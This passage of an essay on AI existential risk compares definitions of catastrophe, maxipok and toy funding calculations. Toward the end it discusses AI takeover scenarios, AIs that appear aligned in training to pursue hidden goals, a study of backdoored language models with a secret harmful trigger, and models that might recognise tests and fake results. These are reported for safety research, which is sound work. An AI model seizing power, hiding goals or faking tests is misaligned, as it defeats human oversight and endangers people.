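One way to estimate the risk is to imagine four layers of protection, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems do arise, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. That chance rises to about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

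They say that the choice of terms makes no substantive difference to their arguments, though a stricter idea of doom makes doom less likely. But the choice can change the estimate a lot. The refuge belongs to the third layer, since the AI's goals are why humans survive there. Suppose, using an invented split, that the layer's 50% consists of a 30% chance of AI systems that leave humans in charge and a 20% chance of a refuge. There is a 25% chance that both earlier layers fail, so the refuge has a probability of 25% × 20%, or 5%. Counting it as an existential catastrophe raises the total from 6.25% to 11.25%.

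The definition also affects how much someone has to prove to show that AI is an existential risk. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies to Cappelen and colleagues that conflict between AIs and humans need not end in destruction. Nation-states favour some people over others and come into conflict with some humans, but that alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Svarc accepts for the sake of argument that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he finds no defence in their paper of the much stronger claim that an AI can usually achieve its goals best by pursuing power even when this destroys humanity.

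The objection is a good one against their definition, which requires at least a loss of autonomy. It would be weaker against a definition that included every permanent loss of control. Under that definition, an AI could cause an existential catastrophe by taking power and keeping it, even if it harmed no one. Critics would still have reasons to doubt that AIs would seek so much power or succeed in getting it, but the argument for AI risk would no longer have to show that control leads to destruction.

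The table compares the wordings. Where a verdict depends on value, 1 and 60 are the two assumed values of the reserve.

| Wording | Would Case 1 count? | Would Case 2 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's "literal human extinction" | No | Only if the changes amount to death for everyone |
| The 2022 tournament's extinction threshold | No | No |
| Carlsmith's fifth claim, permanent disempowerment | Yes | Yes |
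| Carlsmith's sixth claim, existential catastrophe | Yes at 1, doubtful at 60 | Yes if value follows resources, otherwise doubtful |
| The 2021 survey's "drastically less" | Yes at 1; at 60, only if a 40% loss is drastic | Yes if value follows resources; otherwise probably, if a 40% loss is drastic |
| AI Impacts' "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Yes at 1, unclear at 60 | Probably |
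| Cappelen and colleagues' failure to survive | No | Probably, as a loss of autonomy |

### Writing a clearer question

A forecaster can avoid most of these ambiguities by answering several questions instead of one:

- **Loss of control.** What is the probability that, by 2100, AI systems take effectively all power from humans without their agreement? If they do, how likely are humans ever to regain it?
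- **Extinction.** If AI systems take power, what is the probability that every human is dead within 300 years as a result? Do uploads, and people whose minds the AI has altered without consent, count as living humans?
- **Survivors' welfare.** If humans survive, how likely is it that most of them have lives worse than no life? How likely is it that the AI has altered what they want?
- **Fraction of value lost.** How much of the value that humanity could otherwise have expected would be lost in each of these futures?

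The two forecasters at the start of this section would give the same answers about control, extinction and welfare, and a reader could see at once that they disagree only about value. The reader could also replace the forecasters' values with their own. For example, assume that a future without a takeover would be worth 100 points, that the chance of takeover is 20%, and that the chance of extinction after a takeover is 25%. If all survivors live in the reserve, the expected loss is about 20 points if the reserve is worth 1 point and 11 points if it is worth 60.

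The question about value needs to specify what the future is being compared with. In the 2021 survey, "could have been" meant a similar world in which humanity made an enormous effort on AI safety research, not a world with a perfect AI. Without this explanation, a respondent might compare the future with the best one imaginable and judge almost any outcome a drastic loss. Asking for a percentage removes the need to agree on what "drastic" means. One participant in the survey's discussion suggested asking about several thresholds between 1% and 99%, but worried that if respondents saw them all at once, one answer would influence the next.

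Longer questionnaires have other disadvantages. Carlsmith warns that people are often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower total. They may also fail to fully imagine a world in which the earlier claims are true. He adds that very precise wording can exclude scenarios that ought to count. For example, a question that requires AIs to hold "effectively all power" misses a future in which they hold most of it and a few human governments keep the rest. A forecaster can check for these problems by also estimating the combined probability directly and seeing whether the two answers roughly agree.

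A tournament also cannot score every answer. Judges in 2100 could often tell whether humans had lost control, and they could survey the survivors, though altered people might give misleading replies. They could not observe what fraction of humanity's possible value had been lost, and nobody could score any answer if everyone were dead. The answers about value are therefore not ordinary forecasts. It is better to publish them separately, as statements of what each respondent thinks matters, so that readers don't mistake a change in someone's moral views for new information about AI.

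## How the definition changes which safety work looks best

Anyone deciding which safety work to fund has to combine forecasts with judgements about value. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom offered a shortcut he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intended it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and called it a rule of thumb "at best" because preventing existential catastrophes is not the only moral aim.

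Bostrom's argument for maxipok rests on the size of the future. He calculates that even if humanity never leaves the Earth, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much in expectation as saving a million lives. People have limited altruism, and he thinks they should use it where it does the most good. Maxipok differs from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never rule out that a physical collapse that began in some remote galaxy is about to destroy us, so the worst case is the same whatever we do, and Bostrom jokes that under maximin we should therefore all start partying.

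To use maxipok, a funder has to sort every outcome into "OK" and "not OK". If only extinction is an existential catastrophe, the reserve is OK, and so is the suffering world of Case 5. Under Bostrom's own definition, the reserve is not OK, at least if value follows resources. Maxipok then gives no reason to prefer the reserve to an Earth with nobody left alive.

### Two projects

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover, humans survive 75% of takeovers (Greenblatt's guess), and all survivors live in the reserve. A funder can afford one of two projects. Project A cuts the chance of a takeover from 20% to 19%. Project B raises the chance that humans survive a takeover from 75% to 85%, perhaps by making AIs more likely to care a little about people, but leaves the chance of a takeover at 20%.

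Under an extinction-only definition, the risk starts at 20% × 25% = 5%. Project A lowers it to 19% × 25% = 4.75%, and Project B lowers it to 20% × 15% = 3%, so Project B removes eight times as much risk. If every takeover is an existential catastrophe, Project A removes one percentage point of risk and Project B removes none.

A funder could instead compare expected values, with 100 for a future without a takeover, 0 for extinction and v for the reserve:

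- Project A gains 0.01 × (100 − 0.75v)
- Project B gains 0.20 × 0.10 × v = 0.02v

| How the funder compares the projects | Project A | Project B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk removed | 0.25 points | 2 points | B |
| Risk removed, if every takeover is a catastrophe | 1 point | 0 | A |
| Expected value gained, reserve worth 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | A |
| Expected value gained, reserve worth 60 | 0.55 | 1.2 | B |

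The two projects are equally good if the reserve is worth about 36. Someone who values it at more than that should choose Project B.

The example may make Project B look easier than it is. Greenblatt attributes about 15 of his 25 percentage points of extinction risk to industrial expansion, the one danger that an AI's very slight wish to keep people alive would often prevent. In his notes for Redwood Research, he doubts that such a weak wish would save many people from an AI that found killing them useful for taking power, or that actively wanted them dead. A project that made AIs care only slightly more would therefore have to eliminate about two-thirds of the extinction risk from industrial expansion to raise survival by ten points.

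*Beyond Existential Risk* describes, but does not endorse, another rule, which is to maximise the chance that "human-originating civilization" survives. Neither project would have any value under this rule. An AI that replaced humanity would itself be a civilisation of human origin, so a funder following the rule would have no reason to work on AI alignment.

### How counting catastrophes can mislead

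A funder who compares expected values directly has to assign the reserve a value, but doesn't have to decide whether it is an existential catastrophe. A funder who counts catastrophes does have to decide, and can choose the wrong project even if they use an expected-value definition of existential catastrophe.

Suppose the funder values the reserve at 45. Before either project, expected value is 80 + 0.15 × 45 = 86.75. A takeover would lower it to 0.75 × 45 = 33.75, a loss of 61%, so every takeover is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. A funder who wants to prevent the most catastrophes will choose Project A, which prevents some takeovers, over Project B, which prevents none. But Project A adds only 0.66 points of expected value and Project B adds 0.9, so the funder can define catastrophe by expected value and still choose the project that adds less of it.

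The mistake comes from treating all outcomes on the same side of the line as equal. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, has a starker example. An AI that would almost certainly win a fight offers humanity 0.1% of the reachable universe in return for the rest. *Agenda* accepts that alignment would already have failed catastrophically, but regards the deal as vastly better than the fight. If value is proportional to resources, the deal is worth 0.1 out of 100, so it is an existential catastrophe on any definition broader than extinction. Humanity would still get four million of the reachable universe's four billion galaxies, but someone following maxipok would see no reason to prefer the deal to near-certain death.

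Arepo thinks the terminology of existential risk encourages this kind of mistake, because assumptions that began as heuristics have become fixed in it and draw people away from analysing expected value.

### The case against maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* is the most detailed recent criticism of the maxipok rule. In its main example, small terrorist groups have gained the ability to kill everyone with bioweapons. Governments could form a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5%. If surviving without the world government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it (99% × 100) and 95 with it. Someone following maxipok would choose the world government and lose four points of expected value.

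To separate the two effects, *Beyond Existential Risk* compares an action x with a baseline b, in which a person wastes the time or money they have. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it:

gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The term before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", and the term after it is its "trajectory impact". For the world government, these are +1 and −5. The formula also shows why an extinction-only definition undervalues Project A for someone who values the reserve at 60. Only about 0.23 of the project's 0.55 gain comes from preventing extinction. A funder who counts only extinctions would ignore the other 0.32, which comes from replacing some futures in the reserve with better ones.

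Maxipok would still work well if the future were almost certain to be either nearly worthless or extremely good, an assumption *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. The only way to do much good would then be to move probability from the bad group to the good one. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value. The reserve is a counterexample to Dichotomy for someone who values it at 60, since it belongs to neither group, but someone who values it at 1 can count it among the nearly worthless futures.

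One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilisation that passes some ethical threshold might keep improving until it is close to the best possible. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments to keep their existing aims. Different groups might also divide the galaxies among themselves and use them well or badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the best possible.

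One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a heuristic cannot be false and should be judged by how often it leads to good choices compared with other heuristics. This reader also found a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible, in which most arrangements that could become permanent and make the future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those arrangements would then be existential catastrophes, and people following maxipok would already try to prevent them.

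This is a good defence of maxipok for someone who values the reserve at 1, but it does not help someone who values it at 60. Nor does it help anyone choose between two outcomes that are both below 10%, such as extinction and the offer of four million galaxies. Still, the reader was right that showing better actions exist doesn't tell people how to find them. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends working on a wider group of "grand challenges", defined as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. To use that threshold, people would have to estimate small changes in a quantity they can hardly estimate at all.

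Another reader thought maxipok was easier for governments to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This advantage depends on a narrow definition of existential catastrophe. Governments could readily agree that killing everyone is not OK, but they would have to discuss what humanity's future is for to decide whether the reserve is OK.

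### Does it matter how many people would die?

Greenblatt does not expect disagreement about deaths to change what people do very much "on typical worldviews". His example is someone who changes their estimate of the chance that a misaligned takeover causes extinction from 90% to 10%, or the reverse. The survivors would still have lost power, and the future would probably still be much less good.

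If the reserve is worth 1, the disagreement hardly matters, because Project A gains 0.999 points when takeovers have a 90% chance of causing extinction and 0.991 when they have a 10% chance. Projects like B can't match that in this example, since even one that turned certain extinction after a takeover into certain survival would gain only 0.2 points.

If the reserve is worth 60, Project A's gain falls from 0.94 to 0.46 points as the chance of extinction falls from 90% to 10%. A project that turned certain extinction into certain survival would gain 12 points. The forecast matters even more to someone who counts only extinctions, because Project A would remove 0.9 points of risk if the chance of extinction is 90% and 0.1 if it is 10%. Greenblatt's claim therefore holds for people who think a takeover destroys most of what matters whether or not humans survive, but not for people who care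 mainly about whether humans live.

The number of deaths also matters to someone who considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this view for the sake of analysis, and observes that it makes each person's risk of dying salient, whereas existential risk becomes a central concern when we also consider possible future people. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because of better medicine. Building it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, so it raises life expectancy if

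(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Suppose, as before, that the chance of a takeover is 20%. If a takeover would kill 25% of people in expectation, each person's risk of death from it is 5%. If it would kill 90%, the risk is 18%. Both figures are far below 97%, so on this model the disagreement would not change a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. It could change the timing, because when Bostrom lets safety improve over time, a higher initial risk generally favours a longer delay, though usually still less than ten years.

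A model that uses only average life expectancy implies that killing 96% of people today so that the remaining 4% could live for 1,400 years would be an improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. But someone who rejects it can still think that the lives of present people matter a great deal, and for that person Project B may be worth funding even if it does nothing to improve humanity's future beyond Earth.

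### When partial success makes things worse

Project B is an improvement only if the additional survivors have lives worth living. Suppose some of them end up in Case 5, which is worth −50, instead of the reserve. If the reserve is worth 1, Project B does more harm than good once their chance of ending up in Case 5 exceeds about 2%. If the reserve is worth 60, the threshold is about 55%. A funder who counts only extinctions would credit Project B with the same two points of risk reduction even if every additional survivor were miserable.

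A similar worry applies to alignment research as a whole. If nobody did any, an advanced AI's aims would have little to do with human values, and there would be almost no risk of a near miss. If the research succeeded perfectly, the risk would be zero. Between these extremes the risk rises to a peak and then falls, so more research could make a near miss more or less likely, depending on which side of the peak humanity is on.

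People who mainly want to prevent suffering have a special reason to worry about an error that reverses the sign of an AI's goal. Suppose that by default the future will contain only a millionth of the suffering that could physically exist. An AI that successfully minimised suffering could remove that millionth, but one with the sign reversed could produce nearly the maximum. By this crude calculation, giving an AI the goal of minimising suffering increases expected suffering if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Someone who only wanted to create more happiness would have much less to fear from a reversal, because if the future contains little happiness by default, the AI could remove only that small amount.

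Teaching an AI to care about animals and digital minds as well as humans could also make some errors worse. If the AI misunderstood what makes a mind happy, it would create a larger number of miserable creatures than an AI that cared only about humans.

This argument has good replies. The curve describes only the risk from near misses, and an indifferent AI might also cause enormous suffering. Successful alignment would have great benefits that an indifferent AI would never produce. Engineers can also guard against a reversed sign by having independent teams specify the goal and checking that the versions agree. The argument's examples are toy cases, and it is hard to describe a realistic way that doing 95% of the necessary research would produce a world of torment.

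One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the far future would contain vast numbers of lives worse than no life, because the people living them could end them. The reader made an exception for suffering created deliberately to threaten those who want to prevent it. Case 5 seems to be another exception, since its survivors control almost nothing and an AI determined to keep them alive might not let them die.

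Someone who accepts the argument need not oppose alignment research. They could support work aimed at near misses, such as designing AIs whose goals would not become horrifying after a small error. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-Focused AI Safety*, recommends this kind of "fail-safe" approach, on the grounds that avoiding the very worst outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right.

If we judge this work only by the catastrophes it prevents, it has no value when only extinction counts as a catastrophe, or when every takeover does. Moving one percentage point of probability from Case 5 to the reserve would prevent no extinctions or takeovers, but it would raise expected value by 0.51 points if the reserve is worth 1, and by 1.1 points if it is worth 60. The 0.51 figure depends on the extra assumptions needed to value Case 5 at −50 when value follows resources.

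### Preparing for alignment to fail

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests trying to give AIs properties that would still be useful if they were misaligned and humans lost control of them. An AI might care just enough about people to leave them a "small utopia", much like the reserve. It might also lack spite, meaning it would not value frustrating what others want. Before AIs had complete control, a disposition to compromise could help them and humans avoid a destructive conflict.

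How much each of these properties matters depends on what someone values. If value scales with resources, a small utopia adds little, but an AI without spite might avoid creating suffering on many worlds. Someone who values the reserve at 60 would care much more about the small utopia.

Forethought argues that developers who cannot align an AI might still be able to give it these properties, because some properties may be much easier to produce than others. Human values are complex, and willingness to accept human correction may be unnatural and hard to instil. But a lack of spite, or some desire for humans to do well by their own standards, might be common under certain kinds of training. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that some morally good properties may be no harder to train than obedience.

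In *Plan B*, a talk on training AIs to fail less severely, Stastny (2025) adds that an AI might behave well in training only because this would later help it achieve a hidden goal. Many hidden goals would produce the same good behaviour, so training might still influence which one the AI had, even if it failed to remove the misalignment. The AI might also use many of the same mental habits to pursue its hidden goal and to appear aligned, in which case training would affect both.

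He and his colleagues tested the idea on language models they had trained to give harmful help whenever a secret trigger appeared. Without using the trigger, they then trained the models to refuse harmful requests where possible and otherwise to prefer a useless answer to a useful one. When the trigger appeared again, the models gave far fewer of the most harmful answers, whereas ordinary safety training had barely changed their behaviour. This is evidence that training can make a failure less severe without preventing it. But the models were small and the researchers had planted the bad behaviour, so the result shows little about an AI that has developed its own long-term aims.

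The training also made the models slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests in general, though their answers were rarely useful. Stastny would want an AI company to test for this kind of backfire before adopting the method. He is very uncertain about which properties a misaligned AI ought to have.

It would be hard to know whether any of this had worked, because the properties matter most in a world where humans have lost control, and researchers cannot easily put an AI in that situation to see what it does. As a last resort, Forethought suggests training several models in different ways and deploying the one that performs best on tests of the desired properties. It calls this a "hail-mary effort" with a large chance of failure, partly because the models might work out what the tests were for and fake the results.
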